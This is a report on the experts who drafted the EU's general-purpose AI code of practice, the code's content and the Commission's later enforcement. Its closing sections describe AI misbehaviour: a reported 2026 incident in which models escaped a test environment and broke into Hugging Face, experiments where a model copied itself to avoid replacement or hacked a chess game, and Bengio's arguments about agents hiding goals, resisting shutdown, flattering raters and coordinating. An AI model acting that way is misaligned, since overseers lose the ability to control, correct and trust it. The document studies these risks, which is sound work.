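# The chairs and vice-chairs who drafted the EU's general-purpose AI code of practice

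## Who were the thirteen chairs and vice-chairs, and how were they chosen?

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary text that AI companies can follow to show they meet their duties under the AI Act, the European Union's law on artificial intelligence. Thirteen independent experts drafted it between September 2024 and July 2025, as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models, appointed them. The Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories of the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter.

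### What the AI Act asks of providers

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. Some of its rules apply to providers of general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots. These models can competently do a wide range of distinct tasks, and other companies can build them into their own products. A provider develops such a model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market.

According to the European AI Office's *Call for Expression of Interest to Participate in the Drawing-up*, issued in July 2024, the duties come in two layers. Article 53 requires every provider to keep technical documentation up to date and give it to the authorities on request, give information to the companies that build on its model, have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of its training content. Article 55 also requires providers of models with systemic risk to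 assess and mitigate that risk, evaluate the model (including by adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave), protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack, and track and report serious incidents.

Systemic risk here means a risk specific to "high-impact capabilities", which are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. The risk must also be able to spread at scale through products built on the model, and it must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the model reaches so many people or because of foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

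Because capabilities are hard to measure, the Act uses training computation as a stand-in. It presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as additions or multiplications. A chip that performs 10^15 of these a second would take about 317 years to reach that threshold, and ten thousand such chips would take about twelve days. A provider whose model exceeds the threshold may argue that it is an exception and does not pose systemic risk. The Commission may also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above it.

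None of this specifies how much testing is enough or what the documentation must contain. Article 56 therefore requires the AI Office to encourage and facilitate a code of practice that fills in the detail. Providers that follow the code can cite it as evidence of compliance, while others must show compliance by other adequate means. The Commission and the AI Board, where the member states sit, confirmed that the code was adequate. If it had been inadequate, the Commission could have written common rules of its own. According to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*, the underlying rules began to apply on 2 August 2025, and the AI Office can enforce them starting one year later for new models and two years later for existing ones.

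The law leaves this much to a voluntary text because the negotiators could not agree on anything firmer. Zenner and Kutterer (2024), in *Pivotal moment for EU AI regulation*, recall that France, Germany and Italy feared early rules on the models themselves would hold back start-ups such as Mistral and Aleph Alpha, while the European Parliament wanted a comprehensive framework. The compromise left the specifics to codes and technical standards. Commissioner Thierry Breton in particular had pushed for a code modelled on the EU's 2022 code on disinformation. Many auditors had found the first disinformation code, from 2018, too weak, and the Commission responded in part by pressing the participants to accept an independent academic as chair. Zenner and Kutterer conclude that the choice of chairs for the AI code would matter a great deal, since they would be its "de facto pen holders". Both had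 a stake in the subject. Zenner ran the office of Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament (MEP), and Kutterer advised SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk.

### The roster

The AI Office announced the thirteen chairs and vice-chairs on 30 September 2024, the day of the first plenary meeting. The countries and posts below come from its profiles of them, *Meet the Chairs*, which accompany the European Commission's *The kick-off Plenary for the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice took place*.

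| Name and country | Role | Field | Post at appointment |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Group 1: transparency and copyright** | | | |
| Nuria Oliver (Spain) | Co-chair, transparency | Human-centric AI | Director, ELLIS Alicante Foundation |
| Alexander Peukert (Germany) | Co-chair, copyright | Copyright law | Professor of civil, commercial and information law, Goethe University Frankfurt |
| Rishi Bommasani (US) | Vice-chair, transparency | Societal impact of general-purpose AI | Society Lead, Stanford Center for Research on Foundation Models |
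| Céline Castets-Renard (France) | Vice-chair, copyright | Law of AI, data and platforms | Professor of law, University of Ottawa |
| **Group 2: risk identification and assessment** | | | |
| Matthias Samwald (Austria) | Chair | AI for science and medicine | Associate professor, Medical University of Vienna |
| Marta Ziosi (Italy) | Vice-chair | Standards for frontier AI | Postdoctoral researcher, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative |
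| Alexander Zacherl (Germany) | Vice-chair | Systems design, model evaluation | Independent systems designer |
| **Group 3: technical risk mitigation** | | | |
| Yoshua Bengio (Canada) | Chair | Deep learning | Professor, Université de Montréal; scientific director, Mila |
| Daniel Privitera (Italy and Germany) | Vice-chair | AI policy | Executive director, KIRA Center, Berlin |
| Nitarshan Rajkumar (Canada) | Vice-chair | AI research and policy | PhD candidate, University of Cambridge |
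| **Group 4: internal risk management and governance** | | | |
| Marietje Schaake (Netherlands) | Chair | Technology policy | Fellow, Stanford Cyber Policy Center and Institute for Human-Centred AI |
| Markus Anderljung (Sweden) | Vice-chair | AI regulation, governance of computing power | Adjunct fellow, Center for a New American Security |
| Anka Reuel (Germany) | Vice-chair | Technical AI governance | PhD candidate in computer science, Stanford University |

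Group 1 covered the Article 53 duties and had two co-chairs because copyright law and technical documentation require different expertise. The other three groups divided up Article 55 and together wrote the Safety and Security chapter. Group 2 covered the list of risks and the methods for assessing them, Group 3 covered safeguards, including cybersecurity, and Group 4 covered companies' internal risk management, including incident reports.

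The thirteen differed a good deal in seniority. Bengio was a co-winner of the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize. Peukert had worked on copyright for more than 25 years and had recently chaired the European Copyright Society. Schaake, the only former legislator among them, served in the European Parliament from 2009 to 2019. Rajkumar and Reuel had not yet finished their doctorates, and Ziosi was a postdoctoral researcher.

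Their careers also overlapped. Bommasani, Schaake and Reuel were all at Stanford. Rajkumar had co-founded the UK's AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, while advising the British technology secretary. Zacherl had helped build the institute's research team and its team for evaluating autonomous systems. Privitera was lead writer of the International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI, an intergovernmental survey of the evidence, and Oliver sat on its expert advisory panel. The overlap probably reflects the small size of the field in 2024 more than the AI Office's preferences, since few places had practical experience of testing frontier AI for dangerous capabilities, and most of them were outside the EU.

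### The selection

The AI Office opened its call on 30 July 2024 and closed it on 25 August. Academics and other independent experts could volunteer on the same form that organisations used to join the plenary. The European AI Office gave three criteria:

- Expertise in the topics of at least one working group, which a candidate could show through publications, posts, research projects or awards.
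- Ability to do the job, for instance through experience of running large discussions or of condensing comments from many parties.
- Independence, meaning no financial or other interest that could affect the person's impartiality or objectivity. Candidates had to declare any direct or indirect interest related to the code.

The second criterion reflects the chairs' main task, which was to turn input from many people into a draft, take comments on it, and repeat the process in each later round. Nearly 1,000 people attended the first plenary, and the AI Office had already collected almost 430 submissions in a public consultation. The chairs also met the model providers in separate workshops. The AI Office asked for an unpaid weekly commitment, with intensive spells, from September 2024 to April 2025. The final text came out on 10 July 2025, so the work lasted about three months longer than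 the volunteers had signed up for.

By the time the AI Office announced its choice, it had added geographical diversity and gender balance to its stated criteria of expertise and independence. Five of the thirteen are women, none of them in Group 3. Ten are listed with an EU country, but at least four of those ten worked elsewhere: Castets-Renard in Canada, Ziosi in Britain, and Schaake and Reuel in the United States. Zenner and Kutterer had hoped for roughly this mix, with strong EU representation and enough internationally known names to make the code easier for non-EU companies to accept.

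Independence is the hardest criterion for outsiders to check. None of the profiles shows a current post at a company that develops general-purpose models. Zacherl had previously worked at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and Anderljung had been a consultant at EY Sweden. The candidates had to declare their interests to the AI Office, which, as far as the public record shows, never released the declarations. The call had said only that the successful candidates' declarations and CVs "might be made publicly available". The short profiles in *Meet the Chairs* list achievements and positions, but not shareholdings, consulting work or sources of research money. None of this is evidence that anyone had a conflict of interest, but readers have to rely on the AI Office's assurance that the chairs and vice-chairs were independent.

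The Commission's public announcements also omit the number of applicants. A researcher's request suggests that the AI Office showed the plenary a presentation on the applications and the selection process. He asked for a copy in December 2025 through AsktheEU, a website for requesting EU documents. The Commission missed its extended deadline, proposed in February 2026 that he narrow his request to 15 documents, and later sent several batches of files. The correspondence doesn't show whether they included the presentation.

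The call also provided for one chair with a "central coordination role", who would keep the four groups' drafts consistent and consolidate them in close cooperation with the AI Office. Zenner and Kutterer still expected such a person in late August, as a possible ninth appointment. The announcement a month later named chairs and vice-chairs for each group but nobody above them, and no public record shows that the AI Office filled the post afterwards. The chairs and vice-chairs of all four groups jointly presented the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). One of them may have coordinated the work informally, or the AI Office's own staff may have done so, but no published source confirms either.

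### The question from three MEPs

On 24 September, six days before the kick-off, *EU lawmakers question commission's selection of chairs* (Bertuzzi, 2024) reported that three members of Parliament, who did not yet know the names, were asking how the Commission was choosing the chairs. Bertuzzi added that a change in the Commission's leadership might have disrupted the appointments. The announcement did come later than mid-September, when Zenner and Kutterer had expected it.

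The three were Axel Voss of the centre-right European People's Party, Svenja Hahn of the liberal Renew group and Kim van Sparrentak of the Greens. Kroet (2024), in *European Commission appoints 13 experts to draft AI Code*, reported that they wanted to know how the Commission was selecting the chairs and how those chairs could deliver an adequate code in so little time. Digital Watch's *Academics to shape EU GPAI Code of Practice* adds that the group leaders' international expertise was another concern. The appointment of Bengio and three people from Stanford reasonably answered that concern. The worry about time proved reasonable, since the code missed its spring deadline.

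On the day of the announcement, the Commission had still not answered. *3 Written questions of Svenja HAHN*, a page on Parltrack, a site that follows the Parliament's records, lists a question titled "Appointment of Chairs and Vice-Chairs" and dated 5 December 2024. This looks like the formal version of the same question. By then the thirteen had been working for two months and were two weeks from publishing their second draft, so it was too late for an answer to change who drafted the code. No published answer has been found.

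### The complaint about the consultancies

A more serious accusation followed in 2025, concerning the contractors who supported the chairs rather than the chairs themselves. The AI Office had hired a consortium made up of the French consultancy Wavestone, the Italian consultancy Intellera, and the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a Brussels think tank. At the end of April 2025, two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, published an investigation into the drafting process. Table.Media's *GPAI Code of Conduct* (2025) reported that the groups planned to take the matter on 4 June to the European Ombudsman, who examines complaints of maladministration by EU institutions. It also reported that, according to the groups, the Commission had not answered their follow-up questions.

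Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* reports that Microsoft chose Wavestone in 2023 to help roll out Copilot in French companies, and gave it a partner award at the end of 2024, when Wavestone was already working on the code. Accenture, which had bought Intellera in April 2024, described itself as a key partner of Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft and Nvidia. CEPS's corporate members, which paid €15,000 to €30,000 a year, included Apple, Amazon's cloud business, Google, Meta and Microsoft. The groups argued that, under the EU's procurement rules, the Commission should have refused a consultancy with a commercial stake in the outcome. Kroet's *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* quotes the tender's requirement that contractors have no conflicting interests that could harm their performance.

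How much this matters depends on what the contractors did. Insiders told the campaigners that the consortium managed stakeholders, handled communications, prepared meetings, and reviewed or summarised the written comments that fed into the drafting. The first three tasks are mostly logistics, but a summary can shift emphasis without anyone noticing. Nobody has shown that this happened, and Wavestone declined to say which tasks it performed. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management whom the groups consulted, said that ties of this kind do not automatically amount to a conflict of interest. He called the arrangement "not illegal" but possibly problematic from a political or democratic point of view. The complaint did not accuse any of the thirteen of a conflict.

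According to the campaigners' report, model providers had their own workshops with the chairs, and US companies made up nearly half of the invited organisations. Civil society groups got a comparable workshop only after the third draft. The AI Office had publicly announced the provider workshops in its July 2024 call. It justified them by saying that providers were the code's main addressees, and it promised to share the minutes with all participants. The campaigners' sources said they never received the minutes. Kroet reported that the Commission denied that technology companies had had more access than others.

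No decision by the Ombudsman on the June 2025 complaint has come to light. The Brussels Times' *Complaints to EU Ombudsman surge as AI chatbots reshape watchdog's role* reports that the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, described her three open inquiries into AI in 2026, none of them about the consultancies. She may have closed the complaint or declined to open an inquiry. One of the three inquiries involves the code, but it began with an MEP's complaint about possible discrepancies between the code and the AI Act, including on the reporting of energy consumption. In that case she asked the Commission to make its guidance clearer, according to the European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation*.

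## What did they write, and what did they ask of the Commission?

The chairs and vice-chairs published drafts on 14 November 2024, 19 December 2024 and 11 March 2025, and the Commission released the final code on 10 July 2025. Oliver and Bommasani led the transparency chapter, Peukert and Castets-Renard led the copyright chapter, and the other nine led the Safety and Security chapter. Zacherl (2025), one of the nine, also built an unofficial website, *Code of Practice*, which has the full text along with two FAQs and an explainer that the chairs and vice-chairs wrote to answer common questions.

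### Transparency and copyright

The transparency chapter provides a form for the documentation the Act requires. A signatory fills it in when it places a model on the market, updates it when the model changes, and keeps old versions until ten years after the model's release. Companies that build on the model can request the parts meant for them and other information they need, which the signatory must normally provide within 14 days. The AI Office gets only the items it requests, and it must state the legal basis and purpose of each request. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt unless the model poses systemic risk.

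In the copyright chapter, signatories commit to a policy for obeying EU copyright law. That law lets a company run automated analysis on works it can lawfully access, unless the rightsholder has opted out, so the policy must cover how the company detects and respects opt-outs. Peukert and Castets-Renard were careful to say that following the chapter is a way to show that a provider has the policy the AI Act requires, but doesn't settle whether the provider has complied with copyright law itself, which remains a matter for the courts.

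### The safety chapter's cycle

The Safety and Security chapter is much longer and applies only to providers of models with systemic risk. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces it in full. Each signatory first writes a framework describing how it will manage systemic risk, including an estimate of when it expects to have a model more dangerous than any it has built so far. It then goes through a full cycle at least once before placing a model on the market:

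1. **Identify** the systemic risks that the model could pose, and write scenarios for how each could play out.
2. **Analyse** each risk by testing the model, gathering outside information, and estimating how likely and how severe the harm would be.
3. **Decide** whether the risks are acceptable, using criteria that the company set in its framework.
4. **Mitigate** any unacceptable risk with better safeguards or security, then start again from the first step.
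5. **Report** the process and its results to the AI Office before release.

Between full cycles, signatories run lighter tests at trigger points they choose in advance, such as a certain amount of training computation. They also monitor models after release and report serious incidents. The chapter exempts a model from the cybersecurity commitment if anyone can already download a more capable one, presumably because a thief would gain little by stealing the weaker model.

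The chapter leaves companies the most room in the third step, because each one defines what counts as acceptable. Companies must justify their criteria to the AI Office, but the code sets no common limit. In November 2026, three civil society groups, two MEPs and several researchers raised a related problem in an open letter to EU leaders. As Uuk (2026) summarised it in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and the EU needs the capacity to check those claims.

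Every signatory must put four specified risks through this cycle:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm**, where a model makes it much easier to cause an attack or accident.
- **Loss of control**, where people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.
- **Cyber offence**, where a model enables large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, for instance on critical infrastructure.
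- **Harmful manipulation**, where a model enables someone to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers.

### The dispute over the risk list

*Don't water down Europe's AI rules to please Trump, EU lawmakers warn* (Meyer, 2025) traced how the list narrowed. The first draft treated large-scale disinformation and misinformation as systemic risks. The second dropped those words but kept large-scale manipulation that threatened fundamental rights or democratic values, such as election interference. Both drafts also required companies to consider large-scale discrimination. The third draft moved risks to democratic processes and to fundamental rights, including non-discrimination, to a list "for potential consideration". The official summary of changes described these as risks that providers "may choose to assess and mitigate in the future".

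On 25 March 2025, current and former lawmakers who had negotiated the AI Act objected in a letter to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief. They called narrowing a law through a code of practice "dangerous, undemocratic", and warned that a provider with extreme political positions could use its models to distort European elections. Brando Benifei, one of Parliament's lead negotiators and the letter's first signatory, told Meyer that pressure from the Trump administration might explain the change.

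The lawmakers had a good textual argument, because the Act's definition of systemic risk covers harm to fundamental rights and to society as a whole. But the definition also requires the risk to be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. Discrimination meets this condition less clearly than engineering a pathogen does, because much weaker systems can discriminate on a large scale, for instance when they screen job applicants.

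Marietje Schaake, who chaired Group 4, gave a conciliatory reply. She told Meyer that the letter was strongly worded on the law's scope and suggested better language, and that the drafters looked forward to more discussion before the final version. She didn't defend the optional list or promise to drop it. Benifei had met AI Office experts on the day of the letter and was optimistic afterwards.

The lawmakers got part of what they wanted in the final code. Discrimination did not return to the list of specified risks, but signatories must also look for other systemic risks through a structured process that covers public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. A provider therefore has to consider discrimination, but may conclude that its model poses no systemic risk of that kind. The Commission has since described the duties as covering more than the four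 specified risks. ABC News' *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) quotes a Commission statement that names "threats to fundamental rights" alongside them.

Companies objected that the code went too far. In July 2025 Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, announced that Meta would not sign, saying the code created legal uncertainty and included measures that went far beyond the AI Act. Google signed but warned that the code might slow AI development in Europe, especially where it departed from EU copyright law, delayed approvals or exposed trade secrets. The lawmakers were mostly concerned with which risks companies must assess, and the companies with how much work and disclosure the code required, so their complaints conflict less directly than they seem to. The nine chairs and vice-chairs who wrote the safety chapter answered both sides only in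 general terms, writing that it had involved "difficult trade-offs" and "challenging legal constraints".

The timing of the change somewhat supports the campaigners' complaint about privileged access, because the third draft came out before civil society groups had a workshop comparable to the providers'. That doesn't prove that companies caused the change, though the promised minutes of the provider workshops might show whether they did.

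### A scope of five to fifteen providers

When the final code appeared, the nine people who wrote its safety chapter published a joint statement, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces above the chapter. They called the chapter "the best framework of its kind in the world" but said its success depended on several further steps by the Commission.

One of those steps concerned who would have to follow the rules. The nine had written the chapter assuming that only 5 to 15 providers would face systemic-risk duties, and had repeatedly told the AI Office so. They worried that the 10^25 FLOP threshold would soon cover far more providers, with hundreds of models above it within a few years.

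A fixed threshold covers more models each year because large training runs keep getting cheaper and more common. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, modelled this in *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025). Spending on the hardware for the largest training run had been growing about threefold a year, computation per dollar about 1.3-fold, and the length of the run about 1.13-fold. Together, these increase the computation used in the largest run about 4.4-fold a year, close to the historical trend of 4.6-fold. The largest run that Epoch AI had estimated by mid-2025, for xAI's Grok-3, used 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, or 46 times the threshold. If the trend continued for a year, the largest run would be about 210 times the threshold, and a company could be very far behind the leaders and still exceed it.

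By mid-2025 Epoch AI had identified 33 models that probably exceeded 10^25 FLOP, and 22 more that it thought were below the threshold but couldn't rule out. The 33 came from twelve developers: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI, Meta, Mistral, Nvidia, Inflection, ByteDance, Zhipu, Huawei and Aramco. Some of them may not sell their models in the EU. So the threshold still covered roughly as many providers as the nine had assumed, though near the top of their range, and it already included companies that few people would place at the frontier.

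No comparable count for late 2026 has turned up, but a rough estimate can be made from Epoch AI's projection of about 80 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2028 and over 200 by the start of 2030. The first model passed 10^26 in February 2025, about two years after GPT-4 became the first to pass 10^25. If the count above 10^25 follows the same path two years earlier, it will reach somewhat more than a hundred by December 2026. This is probably too high, because developers released fewer models a year in the earlier period. The number of providers must be much smaller, because many of these models share a developer.

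Raising the threshold would only partly solve the problem. Of the models for which Epoch AI gave a numerical estimate in mid-2025, only Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4 would have met a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, and the figure for Claude Opus 4 was speculative. OpenAI's GPT-4.5, at an estimated 6.4 × 10^25, would have fallen below it. The problem grows each year as better algorithms let developers reach the same capabilities with less computation. This is presumably why the nine suggested combining a higher threshold with a quick way for providers to contest the presumption, thresholds based on capabilities, and a public statement that enforcement would focus on risks specific to the frontier.

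Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on local firms, and that Yoshua Bengio supported both a revision and a way for providers to rebut the presumption. Epoch AI's estimates for Mistral's two listed models, 1.1 and 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, suggest that Mistral might benefit from a higher threshold. The Commission can change the threshold on its own through a delegated act, and it planned to brief member states in September 2025. But Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April 2026 that the Commission still hadn't committed to an update, although tens of models were likely to pass the threshold in the following months. No public record shows a change by December 2026.

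### Staff, whistleblowers and foresight

The nine wanted the Commission to expand the AI Office's AI Safety unit to 100 people and the whole team implementing the AI Act to 200. They also wanted it to recruit more like the UK's AI Security Institute, which approaches candidates directly, pays technical staff well above normal government rates and hires quickly.

The unit was still far short of 100 in late 2026. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put the enforcement unit at 36 people in July 2026. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026), citing the New York Times, put the AI Safety unit at about 40 in the autumn. ABC News reported that the AI Office was adding 38 people to monitor companies, but it's unclear whether these are largely the same people. No published figure shows how close the wider team came to 200. Axel Voss, one of the MEPs who had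 questioned the chairs' selection in 2024, said in autumn 2026 that enforcement was "not on the level" he would like.

The request for a whistleblower channel was more successful. The AI Office now has a tool that lets technology workers report illegal conduct confidentially. The nine had also asked for anonymous communication, deadlines for replies, clarity about trade secrets, and the same rights that whistleblowers have when they report to national authorities, but a reporting tool alone doesn't guarantee all of these.

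They were more worried about foresight. They had seen AI Office staff rush from one urgent deadline to the next, and concluded that it was "nobody's job" to follow the frontier of AI and work out what it meant for the Office. They proposed a dedicated unit of people with strong technical records. The Office doesn't appear to have created one, but it now does some of the work. According to Uuk, it presented a survey of technological developments to the Act's Advisory Forum in November 2026, covering capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research. It also appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing, Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

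The nine also asked the AI Office to engage more internationally, since companies' reports would give it information that few other governments had. The EU has become more active. It backed a proposal by Finland and Norway for an international body to monitor AI safety, which 20 other countries also signed, and Virkkunen pursued an agreement through the G7, G20 and UN despite US resistance. But these are mostly efforts by political leaders, and it is not publicly known whether the AI Office has used what it learns from companies' reports in talks with other regulators, as the nine intended.

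### Revision and enforcement

The nine recommended reviewing the code on a regular schedule, for example every two years, with emergency updates only in very rare cases. They also wanted the AI Office to issue guidance between reviews. No revised code had appeared by December 2026, but a two-year schedule wouldn't require one until July 2027.

On 28 October 2026 the Commission's digital department published some guidance, *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a report on how to interpret Commitment 8. This commitment, in the safety chapter, covers who inside a company is responsible for systemic risk, a subject that belonged to Schaake's Group 4. Signatories must assign four kinds of responsibility: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance that the arrangements work. They must also give the people responsible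 enough staff, money, information and computing power, and promote a healthy risk culture. The report interprets the code without amending it. It concentrates on the four responsibilities, which it identifies as most in need of clarification, and provides a detailed checklist.

The Commission's power to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose AI began on 2 August 2026. According to the Commission, the AI Office had spent the preceding year receiving information from providers and holding technical discussions with them about how to assess and reduce systemic risks. The Commission can now demand documents, evaluate models and restrict their access to the market. Fines can reach 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). The powers took effect on schedule, although lawmakers had postponed the Act's rules for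 certain high-risk AI systems until December 2027 and August 2028, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026).

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler, whose firm represents providers, writes that those with systemic-risk models also received questions about Article 55. More than 30 companies received requests, according to *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026), a commentary on the Chinese business news site 虎嗅网. The Commission didn't publish the list of companies, so the public can't check the nine authors' estimate of 5 to 15 providers against its practice.

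The first serious test came in July 2026, when OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 11 September a spokesman said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). In November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about the number of incidents, their effects in the EU and what the companies had changed in response. No public record shows that the Commission had fined a provider or recalled a model by December 2026.

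The incident also exposed a legal difficulty, because the Act generally exempts testing before a model's release. The nine's chapter is broader. Its signatories, including OpenAI, accept that they should assess and reduce systemic risk throughout a model's life, including development before release, and commit to tracking and reporting serious incidents over the same period. But the code is voluntary, and the Commission has yet to show whether it can hold a signatory to a commitment that goes further than the law.

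## What have the leaders of the risk assessment and mitigation groups said about frontier AI risk?

In October 2026, Yoshua Bengio, the chair of Group 3, published an open letter to AI researchers on the news site Transformer, titled *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. In it, he recalls playing down colleagues' warnings about AI for years because he couldn't face the thought that his life's work might do harm. The release of ChatGPT changed his mind because it showed that AI was much more advanced than he had assumed, while nobody knew how to control it. He has worked on AI risks ever since, particularly loss of control.

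### Bengio's argument about agents

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, set out the argument at length. By an agent they mean a system that observes its environment and acts in it to achieve goals. Their case runs roughly as follows:

1. Training gives agents goals that nobody intended. Developers can't spell out everything they would find unacceptable, so an agent may satisfy the letter of its instructions and not the spirit. Or it may learn a goal that produces good behaviour during training and testing but different behaviour afterwards.
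2. Almost any goal is easier to achieve if the agent keeps running, gathers resources and controls its surroundings. An agent may therefore resist being shut down even though nobody trained it to value survival.
3. An agent that is weaker than the people around it does best by hiding such goals until it can act on them. Good behaviour in a test is then weak evidence of safety.
4. As agents get better at hacking, persuasion and programming, a hidden plan becomes more likely to succeed. Restricting an agent to the internet wouldn't help much, because the head of an organisation could do the whole job remotely.
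5. Beyond that point, people couldn't count on striking a deal. Rivals usually keep agreements because neither side is sure of winning a conflict, and a far more capable agent might be sure.

They add that competition between companies and between countries pushes developers towards more autonomous systems, whatever any one of them would prefer.

The first three steps have some experimental support. In *A Potential Path to Safer AI Development*, a May 2025 essay in TIME, Bengio described a model that learned it was about to be replaced and inserted its code into the computer where the new version would run. In another experiment, models that were losing at chess hacked the computer to win. Researchers had set up both situations, so the results show that models can behave this way but not how often they do so in ordinary use. The last two steps are about systems more capable than any researchers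 have tested, and they rest on reasoning and analogy.

Bengio and colleagues don't estimate the probability of catastrophe, which they consider very hard to determine. They rely instead on the precautionary principle that when the possible harm is extreme and its likelihood unknown, developers should assess the risk carefully before taking it. This is less decisive than it sounds, because delay also has drawbacks, such as later medical advances or a lead for a less careful rival. The argument is much stronger if people can get most of the benefits without building the dangerous kind of system, as Bengio and colleagues try to show in the rest of the paper.

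The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 gave Bengio a case outside the laboratory. That September, in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, he offered a set of hypotheses to explain such behaviour. He suggests that models first learn to imitate text by people pursuing their own goals, in which self-preservation is a common theme. Developers then train the models by trial and error, which makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Some of this training rewards human raters' approval, so a model can score well by flattering the raters or withholding information from them. After training ends, the model keeps behaving as if the rewards were still coming. Agents with overlapping goals then have reason to communicate and cooperate, even if nobody told them to. Bengio notes that he uses words like "seek" as shorthand for this mechanism, without implying anything about consciousness.

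If he is right, tighter security would prevent particular incidents but leave the tendency in place, and the tendency could get worse as models improve. Bengio also co-chairs a UN panel of 40 experts, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which examined the same incident and took a similar but more guarded view. In *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the panel said the immediate lesson was that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity, and the graver concern was that current training can lead agents to adopt goals of their own. The panel didn't predict a severe loss of control, but it didn't treat the uncertainty as reassuring. Five days earlier, Bengio had told the news agency AFP that humanity was "losing control" of the technology (RTL Today, *'We're losing control,' AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio tells AFP*, 2026). The panel's wording is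 easier to defend, because the incident showed that control can fail but people did stop it.

### Scientist AI and LawZero

Bengio's alternative is a system he calls Scientist AI, which would explain the world instead of acting in it. It combines a world model that generates theories to explain the data with an inference machine that uses those theories to answer questions in probabilities. In June 2025 Bengio launched LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, to build it. Fortune (2025) quotes him as saying that its models would have a "sense of humility" about whether an answer is right.

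Bengio described the training in an interview with Robert Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, in April 2026. Most of the data would be the same as for today's language models, but with labels that separate facts, such as mathematical proofs and measurements, from things people have said. The system would then have to explain why people said them. If many people say that the Earth is flat, the best explanation is that they hold a false belief. Bengio wants a model that estimates what is probably true, whereas current models predict what a person would say next.

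The first use of Scientist AI would be as a guardrail that estimates the probability that an agent's planned action will cause harm, and blocks the action if that probability is above a limit set by people. This requires only prediction, which a system can do without having goals. To keep Scientist AI from developing goals, Bengio and colleagues would train it on a fixed objective that doesn't depend on its effects in the real world. They would also ask it for predictions about an imagined world in which it doesn't exist, so that an election forecast, for instance, couldn't be a way to influence the election.

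Bengio and colleagues argue that Scientist AI would get safer with more computation. Its training objective has a single best solution, the correct probabilities, and more computation should bring the system closer to it. They contrast this with evidence that current systems become more prone to deception as they grow. But the guarantee holds only with unlimited computation. With finite computation, the guardrail's safety depends on how well the system approximates the correct probabilities for the rare and unfamiliar actions that matter most. Bengio and colleagues also concede that someone could turn Scientist AI into an agent by asking it what to do next and feeding back the results, so it wouldn't prevent deliberate misuse.

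One of Wiblin's two objections was that customers want agents, and Scientist AI isn't one. Bengio replied that the guardrail would make other companies' agents safer in the meantime, and that he now had a way to build an agent from the predictor. The predictor would estimate how likely an action is to achieve the user's goal while remaining safe, and the agent would choose actions based on those estimates. This is a considerable change, because in 2025 the case for safety rested on the system not being an agent. Bengio said the same mathematics gives the agent the same kind of guarantee, but as of April he hadn't published it even for the version without goals.

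The other objection, which I think is stronger, is that frontier AI is advancing so fast and costs so much to match that Scientist AI may arrive too late to matter.

He answered that nothing guarantees success, but that even a 1% chance of everyone dying is unacceptable, so it would be irrational not to try several approaches. That is a good reason to fund the research, but not evidence that it will finish in time. The fastest route LawZero is exploring is to retrain existing open models to behave more like Scientist AI, but this loses the mathematical guarantees.

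Money is less of an obstacle for LawZero than it was. In April it had raised about $35 million from philanthropy. By September it had CAN$300 million from the Canadian and German governments, according to The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026). A frontier-scale model would still cost billions.

### What Bengio wants governments and researchers to do

In the April interview, Bengio said that people using AI to seize power had become a more likely catastrophe than accidental loss of control. He said a small group with very capable AI could watch everyone, shape public opinion and build new weapons, and its rule might be much harder to end than past dictatorships. He had changed his ranking partly because he now saw a technical way to avoid accidents, so the new ranking depends on his confidence in Scientist AI. He also asked companies not to let AI systems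 they can't trust design the next generation, since models often recognise when they are being tested and may only be pretending to be honest.

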